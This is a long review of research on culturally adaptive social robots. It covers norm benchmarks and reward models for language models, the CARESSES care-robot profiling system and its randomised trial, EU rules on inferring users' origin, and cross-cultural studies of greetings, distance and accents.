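In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to improve written answers. They took 1,636 norms from three existing collections, two of which Yerukola and colleagues also used. For each norm, a language model devised up to three combinations of time, place and company in which the norm would matter. They then turned each combination into a short story that ends with a practical question and doesn't state the norm.

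Several language-model programs then checked the stories. One answered the question without seeing the norm, and another compared the answer with the norm. If the story gave the norm away or the answer missed it, a third rewrote the story. Stories that kept failing were discarded, which left 4,192 for 19 cultures. Discarding them removes unclear stories, but it probably also removes norms that the language model doesn't know, which are the ones a robot most needs to learn.

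To train the reward model, Yuan and colleagues had various models answer the questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer fitted the norm. They then formed pairs of answers to the same question in which one had a higher rating. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In training, the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

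The probability is 88% if A scores two points more than B, and 50% if the scores are equal. Training adjusts the reward model to assign a high probability to the ratings GPT-5.6 Sol gave.

A robot's answer can be polite and still recommend something that breaks a local norm. One example involves a farewell party at a German workplace, where the norm is to open a gift on receiving it. General reward models preferred an answer in which the recipient thanked everyone warmly but put off opening the gift. The new reward model preferred the answer in which the recipient opened it in front of the group.

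The simplest use is to let a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With 16 answers per question, this raised the average rating on the researchers' own test from 3.60 out of 5, for an answer picked at random, to 3.92. The best general reward model reached 3.83, although it was more than 17 times as large. Yuan and colleagues also used the scores for training, making an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its question. This raised Qwen3-4B from 3.27 to 3.69, and adding a reward for identifying the relevant norm raised it to 3.86.

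GPT-5.6 Sol rated both the training answers and the test answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers which that model rates highly. But its ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as people agreed with each other. On a separate benchmark with its own scoring, Qwen3-4B improved from 56.2 to 60.3 with both rewards, while Qwen3-8B fell from 60.1 to 58.8, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to badly formatted answers. The method seems to help weaker models most. It has only been tried on text, so it has been tested on decisions such as whether to open the gift, but not on physical actions such as how to take it from someone's hands.

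### Following norms that the task doesn't mention

Each task in NormAct involves a norm that the instruction doesn't state. A robot asked to wash its hands should also turn off the tap, and one asked to collect a toy from a pickup point should join the queue. NormAct has eleven kinds of task, with 50 scenes each. Zhao and colleagues scored the models' actions and ignored their explanations, so a model got no credit for writing about politeness if it jumped the queue.

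On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro completed the stated task in 67.3% of trials but followed the norm in only 26.4%. The table shows how these rates changed when the prompt contained some help. The averages for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are calculated from the results for all three models.

| Help in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro: norm followed | Gemini 3 Pro: norm followed and task done | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7: norm followed | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7: norm followed and task done |
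|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 49% | 42% | 41% | 30% |
| The exact rule | 71% | 57% | 61% | 46% |
| Retrieved general norms | 25% | 23% | not tested | not tested |
| Description of relevant details in the scene | 67% | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| Hint from a small trained model | 50% | 47% | not tested | not tested |

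The retrieval program searched more than 150,000 written norms and added the five that seemed most relevant, but this didn't help. Stating the true norm worked very well in CultureLens, probably because CultureLens supplied the one norm that fitted the situation, while the retrieval program had to find it. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so a better search might help.

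Describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models know the norms but fail to apply them to what they see. This is plausible for some tasks, such as crossing a road, where the description only mentions a visible marked crossing. For other tasks, the description nearly states the norm. When the robot has to find a ball in someone's bedroom, the description includes an instruction to consider whether it should go in. Gemini then stayed out in 94% of trials but completed the task properly in only 20%, so it often found no polite way to help.

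The small model that supplies hints is more practical because it works from the camera image without a person's help. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 generated images, 100 for each of eleven kinds of task. It identified the right norm in 67% of the test scenes, but those scenes covered the same eleven kinds of task, so it is unclear how well the model would work on other kinds.

NormAct also treats each norm as universal. To pass the queueing task, the robot has to go to the end of the line before it asks for service. In Spain, people often ask who is last and then wait wherever they like. A robot that did this would fail the task, so a hotel in Madrid couldn't use the score to tell whether a robot queues properly there.

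### Generating touch from text

Ren and Belpaeme (2025), in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to describe ways to express twelve emotions by touching a bare forearm, in a Chinese, a Belgian or an unspecified cultural context. Half of the descriptions had a robot touching a person, and the other half had a person touching a robot. One description of anger for Belgium was a swift slap to the back of the hand, while one for China was a quick, firm drag down the arm.

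Of the 90 participants, 36 were Chinese, 36 were Belgian and 18 had no specified cultural background. Each participant read 36 descriptions without feeling the touch, chose the emotion from a list and said whether the touch was appropriate. Half of the Chinese and half of the Belgian participants read descriptions written for the other culture.

When the cultures matched, both groups recognised anger, fear, surprise, love, gratitude and sympathy more often than chance. They didn't reliably recognise happiness, sadness, disgust, embarrassment, envy or pride. Chinese participants identified anger and love 50% of the time each, compared with 8% expected from guessing. When the cultures didn't match, Belgian participants recognised only love, and Chinese participants recognised two emotions.

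This result could mean that the models captured real differences between the cultures, or that mentioning a culture made the touches harder for outsiders to understand without making them any clearer to insiders. The second explanation fits the results from participants without a specified background, who read descriptions with no cultural context and recognised the same six emotions about as well as insiders did. Giving the neutral descriptions to Chinese and Belgian participants would test this explanation. If they did just as well with those, the neutral version would be the better default for everyone.

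People were more willing to accept a person touching a robot than a robot touching a person. When the cultures matched, Belgian and Chinese participants both judged 29% of the robot's touches inappropriate, but only 12% of the touches a robot received. When the cultures didn't match, the 29% rose to 40% among Belgian participants and 35% among Chinese participants. These numbers are probably too low for a real robot, because participants were told to accept a touch if it could be appropriate in any scenario.

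Even the recognised emotions are of limited use at a reception desk, where touches such as slapping would be inappropriate. Gratitude seems more useful, but Chinese participants took the touches meant to express it for love more often (19 times) than for gratitude (15 times). A robot should therefore thank guests in words, without touching them.

### Norms that no text contains

Some norms are so local that nobody has written them down. A new employee in a care home soon learns who may change the television channel and where residents queue for snacks. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn such rules by watching. They placed a model in a simulated community, such as a café, with an arbitrary rule about which door to use or when to move. Whenever anyone broke the rule, a red cross appeared on them. After 200 steps, the model had to complete new tasks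 without breaking the rule.

Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so the difficulty was mostly in working out the rule. The models learned mainly from their own mistakes and hardly at all from other people's correct behaviour. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly took the rule to be that nobody could come near members of another group. It did not drop this rule when others broke it 173 times without penalty, but only after it was penalised itself.

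A care robot that learns this way would have to offend residents before it learned their rules, and real disapproval is much harder to notice than a red cross. Fine-tuning helped little, as a small model that never succeeded before training reached a success rate of 13.7% on new rules of the same type. For now, it's better for staff to tell the robot the rules on its first day.

### Can text replace recordings?

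Collecting text costs far less than recording people, and text covers more places. CultureLens has norms for 75 countries, while the largest gesture collection described earlier has speakers from four. Text can also include rare events, such as a farewell party, that a camera in a lobby might not record in a year.

Much of this text is second-hand. The Cultural Atlas describes other countries for Australian readers, and at least two of these projects depend on it. In CRISP, language models also extracted many of the norms, wrote the stories, produced the answers and rated them. Each step can replace a local habit with the model's version of it. Shen and colleagues similarly criticise simulated conversations between people from different cultures for lacking the grounding and variety of real ones.

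Checks by local people can find some of these problems. For *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had a model write 1,264 scenarios for China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. People from these cultures checked 20 scenarios from each. They considered 96% of the 100 plausible and 90% free of stereotypes. Most of the scenarios with stereotypes involved the roles of Japanese women. If "most" means at least six of the ten, then at least 30% of the Japanese scenarios contained stereotypes, compared with 10% of the whole sample.

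In the experiment, small models talked to simulated locals and learned from their reactions. Liu and colleagues found that the models followed the norms better when they could store lessons from earlier conversations. But one language model, Gemma4-31B, played all the locals and judged the results. The small models were therefore learning how Gemma4-31B portrays a Japanese host, which may differ from how Japanese hosts behave.

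The results also depend on the models tested, and nobody appears to have repeated any of these experiments with newer ones. This matters most for the touch study, which used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. NormGym used later models from the same three companies as NormAct, but it is a different test, so its results don't establish whether the later models would do better on NormAct. Models larger than the three tested in CultureLens might also be harder to mislead, since the largest of those resisted false norms best.

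Written norms rarely include timing, distance or movement, and better models won't solve this problem. A text may state that Germans open gifts at once, but not how long they spend admiring the wrapping. The robot shopkeeper in Japan could learn from recordings to wait 17 seconds before offering help, but an etiquette guide is unlikely to include that number. A language model will supply a number if asked, but the developer can't tell whether it was measured or guessed.

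Text can replace recordings when a robot chooses words or makes simple decisions, such as whether to open a gift or enter a bedroom. The robot still needs local recordings or measurements to decide how close to stand, when to speak and how to move. A hospital could ask a language model to list situations its robot may face, with a rule for each, and have receptionists and patients correct the rules. The robot's developers could then observe people in the entrance hall for a few days to set distances and pauses.

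## Moving from a group default to the individual user

The CARESSES project worked out a detailed method for moving from a first guess about a user's group to a profile of the individual. Its researchers wrote the software for Pepper robots serving English, Indian and Japanese care home residents.

### From nursing guidelines to a first guess

The project's experts in transcultural nursing, the study of how culture affects care, began by writing scenes in which a robot helps an older person. Under the project's plan, described by Bruno and colleagues, the experts would check their assumptions against films of older people with their caregivers in sheltered housing, and a panel would then remove stereotypes. *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting guidelines. Each one includes a group, a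 situation, a topic or action, some questions for the robot to ask, and how likely the guideline is to suit a member of the group. One guideline is to talk to English women in the afternoon about hobbies such as bridge or book clubs. Another recommends Bollywood films for Indian users.

The software turns the experts' ratings into probabilities, from 5% for "very low" to 40% for "high" and 70% for "very high". Sgorbissa and colleagues chose rough steps because exact figures for most habits don't exist. The experts rated the Bollywood guideline "high", but a probability of 40% would mean that most Indian users don't watch such films. The low figure matters if the robot acts on the guess, but hardly matters if the robot only uses it to decide what to ask first.

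The knowledge base has three layers. The first lists everything the robot can do or talk about and is the same for all users. The second gives separate likelihoods for English, Indian and Japanese people, and the third holds what the robot knows about one person. Because all users share the first layer, the robot can record that an Indian user dislikes Bollywood and loves Clint Eastwood. An entry about the person always overrides one about the group.

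The robot starts with the most likely topic it hasn't asked about, but works from the general to the particular. Before asking Mrs Smith, a fictional English user, whether she drinks green tea at breakfast, it asks whether she has breakfast at all. A yes sets the likelihood for her to 1, a no sets it to 0, and "sometimes" gives a value in between. Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues, in *Culturally-Competent Human-Robot Verbal Interaction*, let only direct answers change the profile. When users talked freely, the robot waited for them to finish but did not analyse what they said.

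Asking the user works less well for actions, because a robot can't ask how to greet someone before greeting them. In a demonstration with Kabir, a fictional Indian user, Pepper opened with a namaste, and the software ignored his reaction. The questions can also be clumsy. In a sample dialogue, the robot tells Mrs Smith that older English people usually prefer to be called by their surname, then asks whether it should use hers. "What should I call you?" would get the same answer without generalising about older English people.

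The group likelihoods are least risky when the robot uses them only to order options. Pepper's tablet can show only a few choices at once, and it shows the most likely ones first. An English woman can still scroll down and ask for the direction of Mecca, so a wrong guess delays her by a few seconds.

### Does the first guess save time?

In *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019) tested whether knowing a person's group helps a robot learn about that person faster. In an online survey, 124 Italians and 35 Germans answered 122 questions about eating, breakfast, sport, holidays and dealing with other people. The researchers simulated robots that asked these questions in different orders, and counted how many questions each robot needed to find the ones a person had answered yes to. With the best method, a robot found half of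 a person's yes answers using less than half as many questions as it needed with a random order.

Skipping follow-up questions after a "no" saved time but caused errors. For about two thirds of the Italians and three quarters of the Germans, the robot would have missed at least one "yes" because people's answers were inconsistent. Someone who says they don't have breakfast may still drink coffee every morning. Treating a clear "yes" as an 80% probability and a clear "no" as a 20% probability was about as fast and missed nothing.

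The nationality label contributed less than these results suggest. Simulated robots that began with no assumption about nationality, or by assuming an Italian was Japanese, also beat the random order because they adjusted to the answers. Starting with the right nationality helped with the Italians but made little difference with the Germans, many of whom had lived in Italy. For the Germans still living there, the Italian default generally worked better than the German one. The label was more useful for holidays than for sport. Bruno and colleagues wrote the questions after reading about typical Italian, German and Japanese habits, which probably favoured topics where nationality matters.

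### How one answer spreads to other topics

The software also uses each answer to revise its estimates for topics it hasn't raised. It uses a Bayesian network with the user's culture at the top and all the topics below, so an answer changes the estimate of the user's culture, which changes the likelihood of everything else. If an Indian woman says she loves bridge, the robot also raises the probability that she likes other English hobbies. After Kabir mentioned wearing a kimono and gave some more answers about clothes and hobbies, Pepper asked him about Japanese breakfasts.

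An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose the robot initially gives an Indian user a profile of 80% Indian, 10% English and 10% Japanese. It assumes that 40% of Japanese people and 5% of the others like wearing a kimono, and that 70% of Japanese people and 5% of the others have miso soup for breakfast. At first, it puts the chance that he has miso soup at 11.5%. When he says he likes kimonos, the Japanese share of his profile rises to

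(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 47%

and the chance of miso soup rises to 36%. If he also likes sumo, and the percentages for sumo are the same as for kimonos, the Japanese share reaches 88% and miso soup 62%.

The robot no longer treats the user as a typical Indian, but it now treats him as typically Japanese. The error comes from the network's assumption that, among people of the same culture, liking kimonos is unrelated to liking sumo. The network therefore counts the two answers as independent evidence of a Japanese background, although both may stem from one holiday in Kyoto.

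*Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents* (2022), which describes a later version of the system, calls the resulting picture of the user "stereotype-free", which is too strong. Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019) offer a better defence in *Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot*, where they argue that the robot takes nothing for granted and confirms each guess by asking. In conversation, a wrong guess then usually leads to nothing worse than an odd question. But the robot often has to choose a greeting, speaking volume and distance without asking, and the software stores these in the same way as hobbies. In principle, the robot could bow to Kabir because of his kimono.

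Some links between topics are reasonable. When a user says he is Hindu, the robot raises its estimate that he has a prayer room at home, and asks him about it. This guess is based on his religion and would make sense whatever his nationality. A designer could keep direct links like this one, remove those based on nationality, and use guesses only to order the questions.

### How much weight the group default should get

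In CARESSES, one clear no overrides the group default for that topic. A more gradual method treats the default as a number of imaginary earlier observations and adds the real ones:

estimate = (weight × group default + times accepted) / (weight + times offered)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a group accept a topic of conversation 60% of the time, and the designer gives this default the weight of 10 observations, as if the user had already accepted 6 of 10 offers. If the user then refuses the topic three times, the estimate falls to 6/13, or 46%. With a weight of 100, it falls only to 60/103, or 58%, and the robot will keep bringing the topic up.

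| Weight of the default (invented) | After one refusal | After three refusals | Refusals needed to halve the estimate | Typical difference between a person's own rate and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 24% | 2 | 28 points |
| 10 | 55% | 46% | 10 | 15 points |
| 100 | 59% | 58% | 100 | 5 points |

The right weight depends on how much people in the group differ from each other, shown in the last column as a standard deviation. If *p* is the group average and *s* is the standard deviation of people's own acceptance rates, the right weight is *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² − 1. A weight of 100 is correct only if nearly everyone in the group would accept the topic between 50% and 70% of the time. Hardly any topic gets such similar responses from everyone. Some people love talking about cricket, for example, and others can't stand it.

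To choose the weight, the designer needs repeated observations of the same people. The size of the survey is the wrong basis, because a survey of 1,000 people can establish the average very precisely even if those people differ widely. Without repeated observations, a weight of about 2 is a sensible start for conversation topics, especially as most of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. A higher weight suits conventions that nearly everyone in a building follows, such as the side on which people pass.

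Giving the group default too much weight does not harm typical users, because the default suits them anyway, but unusual users have to refuse again and again. Giving it too little weight makes the robot overreact to a misheard answer or a bad mood, though the robot can reduce that risk by repeating the answer back and by counting three refusals in one afternoon as one. The formula should apply only to behaviour the robot has to interpret, such as a change of subject. If someone says "please don't talk to me about cricket", the robot should stop at once, whatever the weight.

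### Ways to learn a user's background

CARESSES used the simplest method, letting users declare their own group. The profile can also be a mixture. Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues suggest that for an Italian woman from Alto Adige, a German-speaking province, the robot might start with 70% Italian, 30% German and 0% Japanese. But every group should start with at least a small share, because in a Bayesian network a group that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the user says, even if she has spent ten years in Osaka.

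A robot often doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. In *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022) argue for starting from group knowledge, and would extend it from culture to gender, age, disability and sexual orientation. They doubt that any system could learn everything about a person from interaction alone. But two of the three robots they imagine rely on facts about one person. A supermarket robot asks Andrea, who is non-binary, how to address them. Another robot hands things to Michele, who uses a wheelchair, from his right because his left arm is paralysed. Only the third robot needs group knowledge, which it uses to impress a woman who grew up in Sri Lanka with information about the country.

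A robot can infer little about a user's preferred manners from their choice of language, but staff records can contain more. In CARESSES, relatives and caregivers can enter facts about the user before the robot starts work, which helps when the user has trouble explaining their wishes. However, a son may describe his mother as she was 20 years ago, and her admission form may list a religion she no longer practises. The robot should check such entries with her where it can.

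Guessing is the weakest way to learn a user's culture. Most users could simply tell the robot, although Rehm, Bee and colleagues defend guessing from behaviour, as in the CUBE-G demonstration, on the grounds that information about a user's culture is only indirectly available. In a scene that the CARESSES experts scripted, Pepper notices that Mrs Chakrabarti is wearing a sari, concludes that she is Indian and greets her with a namaste. The guess is right because the experts wrote the scene that way, but at a real reception desk a woman in a sari may be a British guest on her way to a friend's wedding.

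Faces, names and accents are also unreliable guides to a user's culture. A surname may come from a husband, an accent may come from a few years at school abroad, and a face cannot show where someone grew up. If robots often assign users to the wrong group, a group default loses its advantage.

### What EU law says about guessing and storing origin

The EU's AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion or certain other characteristics. Biometric data come from technical processing of bodily or behavioural features, such as a face or a voice. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. It has narrow exceptions, such as for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, but none covers a hotel robot that guesses a guest's race from a camera image to choose a greeting.

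The ban mentions race but not ethnic origin. A system that infers ethnic origin from biometric data without inferring race may therefore fall outside it, but would still count as high-risk, because the Act puts biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics in that class. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed these requirements for this class from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Race and ethnic origin are so hard to separate that a designer would be foolish to rely on the distinction.

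A name is not biometric data, and clothing probably isn't either, so the ban does not cover every kind of guess. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers much of what the ban leaves out. It prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This applies to information from staff records as well as guesses. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive even if they reveal this information only indirectly. A profile that records a prayer room and a fondness for Diwali may therefore need the same protection as one that states "Hindu".

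Where the profile is stored also matters. In *Culture-Aware Cloud Services for Autonomous Conversation*, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa describe a version of CARESSES in which the robot first sends the user's background culture, language and full name to a remote server. Using a server lets a cheap robot or a phone use the same large knowledge base. But the server could choose topics just as well if the robot sent a random number instead of the name and inserted the name itself before speaking.

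### Giving the robot the rules of the house

A designer can avoid most of these problems by giving the robot the rules of the place where it works instead of group labels. A family might tell the robot to serve grandparents first and knock before entering a bedroom. A hotel might tell it to nod to every guest, stay one metre away and address them formally.

This works only if the robot follows the rules when they contradict what it learned in training. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes, where a model receives camera views, household rules and what residents say, and chooses the robot's words and actions. One part of the test has 100 scored episodes about a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. In 11 of them, the researchers reversed the rules, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders.

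Seven models each attempted these 11 episodes. They passed 57 of the 77 attempts with the original rules, and 56 of those 57 again when the rules were reversed. The models were evidently following the written rule rather than a general idea of Korean customs. The same tendency to follow stated norms made models easy to mislead with false ones in CultureLens, so a household should control who can add rules.

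The 98% result leaves out the 20 attempts that failed under the original rules, so it isn't the overall rate at which robots follow house rules. Six of the seven models each passed between 77% and 87% of all 100 Seollal episodes, while the much older GPT-4o passed 37%. Models that anyone can download passed between 27% and 72% without extra training, which matters for a cheap robot that has to run its own model. Kim and colleagues note that the residents were simulated and that one family's customs cannot represent other households or cultures.

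Written rules also don't settle what to do when residents disagree. The models did worst on the test episodes where requests affected several people, and even the best, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 77% of them. A family should therefore state whose wish takes priority when two people want different things.

House rules can be combined with individual preferences. In the LUDIUS test, a resident may mention a favourite drink on Tuesday and expect the robot to remember it on Thursday. The robot may rely on a stated preference immediately, but it must observe a behaviour at least twice before assuming a routine. This distinction is sensible for real robots too, because having a glass of wine late one evening doesn't mean that someone wants one every night.

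The best argument for group knowledge is that some people can't tell the robot what they want. Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues point out that older or disabled people and children may need more help but be less able to describe their needs. For a woman with advanced dementia who grew up in Mumbai, a guess based on her background may be better than the hotel-style nod, though relatives who know what she used to enjoy are a better source than a national average. However, CARESSES planned its trial for people with enough cognitive ability to take part, so the trial couldn't show whether the method works for those who need it most.

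The CARESSES guidelines would still be useful as a checklist for setting up the robot. Staff could go through them with each new resident and ask about forms of address, food, prayer and private rooms, without assigning anyone to a group. Some already apply to everyone, such as the guideline that the robot should ask before entering a bedroom.

### Seeing, correcting and switching off the profile

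A user can correct a profile only if they can see it. The robot's screen should list each entry in plain language and show whether it came from the user, a relative, a member of staff or a guess. This list is easier to produce if the software stores likelihoods based on the user's group separately from facts about the user, as CARESSES does. The guesses should be the most prominent entries, because the user has had no chance to object to them.

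Correcting an entry must also undo its effects on other entries. If the kimono answer was a misunderstanding and the user deletes it, the chance of miso soup in the invented example should drop from 36% back to 11.5%. In a Bayesian network, the program can remove the answer and recalculate. This is harder with a language model that writes summaries of past conversations, because the mistake may remain in a summary after the original entry is gone. The developer should record which entries each summary used and rewrite the affected summaries after a correction.

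Users need two separate switches. One turns off guesses based on group membership, so that the robot uses the site's usual manners but still remembers that Mrs Christou likes to be called Kyria Maria. The other turns off memory altogether. Neither should make the service slower or worse, or people will leave these features on just to avoid poorer service. The GDPR already supports much of this. People can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a guest who agreed by tapping a button must not have to write to the head office to withdraw.

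The robot also has to keep the profile private from other people in the building. In LUDIUS, judging what to share with whom was among the models' three weakest skills, which had average pass rates of 63% to 68%. A robot in a shared lounge should therefore never read a profile aloud, and should show it only after the user has identified themselves. Relatives' privacy needs protection too because, according to the project's plan, the system may store their names and addresses.

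How long to keep a profile depends on the service. A hotel can delete it when the guest checks out, unless the guest wants it kept for the next visit. In a care home, the robot should keep what it has learned but check it with the resident from time to time, because someone who enjoyed talking about cricket last year may be tired of it now.

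## Testing whether adaptation helps users

A robot may store a resident's preferred name, favourite films and usual breakfast and still not help her. When the CARESSES project began, Bruno and colleagues claimed that cultural competence would make care robots more acceptable and more effective. They relied partly on experiments in which people from the United States and China trusted a robot more when it followed their own culture's norms. The project ended with a randomised trial in care homes, and no larger trial of the same kind seems to have followed there or in hotels or shops.

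### The CARESSES trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of care home residents in 2019. One group got a Pepper robot with the full software, which had information on whether the resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese. Another got a Pepper with a more limited version that lacked this information. The third had no robot and continued with usual care. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks. The robot stayed in one spot and talked, played music, videos and games, and helped residents call their relatives. Neither the residents nor the staff knew which version a resident had.

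Participants were hard to recruit. In *The CARESSES study protocol*, Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) planned for 45 residents, 15 from each culture. Staff at eight homes in England and one in Japan nominated 134 people, of whom 99 were suitable, but only 35 started and 33 finished. The most common reason for declining was being too tired. Of those who finished, 15 were English, 15 were Indian and 3 were Japanese, so the results are mostly about people living in English care homes.

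The table shows average scores at the start and after two weeks, except that the residents first rated the robot's cultural competence after one week.

| Measure | Adapted robot (12 people) | Control robot (11 people) | Usual care (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Freedom from limits caused by emotional problems (0 to 100, higher is better) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
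| Loneliness (8 to 32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence of the robot (0 to 28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | no robot |

Changes in emotional wellbeing were significantly better with the adapted robot than with usual care (p = 0.019), as were those in the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Loneliness fell slightly with both robots and rose slightly without one, but these differences were not significant. Physical health did not change significantly either.

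Most of the gap in emotional wellbeing comes from a decline among the residents without a robot. Scores in this usual-care group fell by 15.2 points, while those in the adapted group rose by 6.3, which was not a significant change. The usual-care residents had been receiving the same care all along, so it is odd that they felt so much worse after two more weeks of it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some may have been disappointed when other residents got a robot and they did not.

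The standard deviation in the usual-care group also rose from 13 to 30, which suggests that a few residents declined sharply while the others changed little. In a group of ten, if two people's scores each fall by 70 points, the average falls by 14. Illness or bereavement unrelated to the robots could have caused such drops.

Papadopoulos and colleagues list 24 results, covering 12 outcomes in each of two comparisons, and only two are significant. With that many tests, chance alone would probably produce about one significant result. Neither of the two would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

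### Comparing the two robots

Both significant results come from comparisons with having no robot. They could be due to company, novelty or the attention of the researchers, who watched every session from nearby. Only the comparison between the two robots can show whether the cultural part of the software helped, and Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference between them.

The result closest to statistical significance was on the scale for limits caused by emotional problems (p = 0.066). The adapted group's score stayed roughly level, while the control group's fell by 27 points. The scale has only three yes-or-no questions, so among 11 people that fall amounts to nine changed answers. For the total mental health score, the text of the paper gives p = 0.065 for the difference between the two robots. The table gives the same figures for the adapted robot against usual care,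 so one of them must be wrong.

The residents rated the two robots similarly for cultural competence. After two weeks, the adapted robot averaged 22.4 out of 28 and the control robot 21.3. Papadopoulos and colleagues report no statistical test of this difference. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in the control robot's favour to about 4 points in the adapted robot's favour.

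Both scores rose in the second week, when both robots began to use what they had learned about the individual. Papadopoulos and colleagues' totals show that the control robot gained 1.8 points and the adapted robot 1.6, although they write that the adapted robot improved more. These gains fit the idea that learning about the person matters more than knowing the group, but the researchers acknowledge that residents may simply have become used to the robot.

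Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control robot made guesses about residents and so was not a neutral baseline. It might bow to an English resident and then ask whether she enjoyed sumo wrestling or Bollywood films. A human carer who knew nothing about her would probably say hello and ask what she enjoyed. The control robot also had less knowledge to draw on and did not carry an answer over to related topics. If residents had done better with the adapted robot, the reason could have been that it guessed well, that it had more to talk about, or that the control robot guessed badly.

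### Advice, greetings, distance and accents

Shorter experiments can separate these influences more easily. Lim and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found mixed evidence that people respond better to a robot that follows their own culture's norms. They conclude that cultural sensitivity seems to help acceptance overall, but that individual preferences also have a strong influence. They add that small samples and inconsistent methods make it hard to generalise. The studies had between 2 and 27,801 participants, and the largest were opinion surveys. Most of the experiments that directly compared robots with different cultural manners had between 20 and 61 participants. Lim and colleagues also doubt that a robot needs such manners for simple physical tasks, since people are good at adapting to unfamiliar behaviour.

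The largest of these experiments, reported in *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010), measured whether people changed their decisions after a robot gave them advice, either directly or by implication. It had 320 participants in 160 teams, half in China and half in the United States. Chinese participants changed their decisions more often when the robot implied its advice, while Americans did so more often when it was direct. But the Chinese participants also had a more negative attitude to robots and relied less on the advice overall, so matching the robot's style to their culture did not remove their reservations.

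Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, staged video calls with a humanoid robot for 61 Egyptian and Japanese participants, none of whom noticed that the calls were recordings. Everyone saw two versions, which were the same robot in different colours. One bowed, said "Konnichiwa" and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. The other raised its hand, gave an Arabic greeting and spoke English with an Arabic accent.

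Egyptians generally preferred the Arabic version and Japanese participants the Japanese one. Egyptians with no experience of Japanese culture frowned or showed other discomfort 0.83 times per person with the Japanese version, but only 0.06 times with the Arabic one. They also returned the Arabic version's greetings twice as often (26% against 13%). Egyptians who knew Japan, and Japanese people who lived in Egypt or took an interest in the region, fell between the other two groups on most measures. Familiarity with the other culture therefore seems to matter as well as nationality, and it is harder for a robot to identify.

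Language and gesture changed together in this experiment, so it is hard to tell which people liked. When Trovato and colleagues asked about them separately, Egyptians with no experience of Japan preferred the Arabic version's English by 1.39 points on a five-point scale, but its gesture by only 0.17. For the corresponding Japanese group, the gesture made more difference (0.56) than the English (0.11). A robot with a clear voice and a plain nod might have satisfied many of the Egyptians. The signs of discomfort are also less reliable than they appear, because the examiner who noted them also ran the video and knew which version was playing.

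Distance is a cleaner test because it does not involve language. In the 2013 experiment by Eresha and colleagues, Arab participants placed a small robot closer than Germans did. The same 24 people, 12 from each group, then had short conversations with robots at both groups' preferred distances. Lim and colleagues report that these conversations gave no strong evidence that people felt better about the robots at their own group's distance. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference. Or people may choose a spot for a robot when asked but hardly mind if it stands 20 cm from that spot.

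Later publications often mention only the difference in placement. The 2026 review *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* takes this difference as a sign that a single distance may not suit every culture. A designer who read only that review would probably add separate distances for Germans and Arabs, although the test of whether this helps people found no clear effect.

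People don't always prefer a robot that resembles them. Obremski, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of mixed-cultural speech on the stereotypical perception*, showed 218 native speakers of English or German a video of a virtual robot advertising software in English. Half heard it speak standard American English, and half heard it speak with a German accent. The native German speakers gave the accented robot 2.54 out of 5 for competence, against 3.22 for the standard version, and 2.63 against 3.17 for credibility. The researchers had expected them to rate the accented robot as warmer and more competent, but the accent had no significant effect on their ratings of its warmth or likeability.

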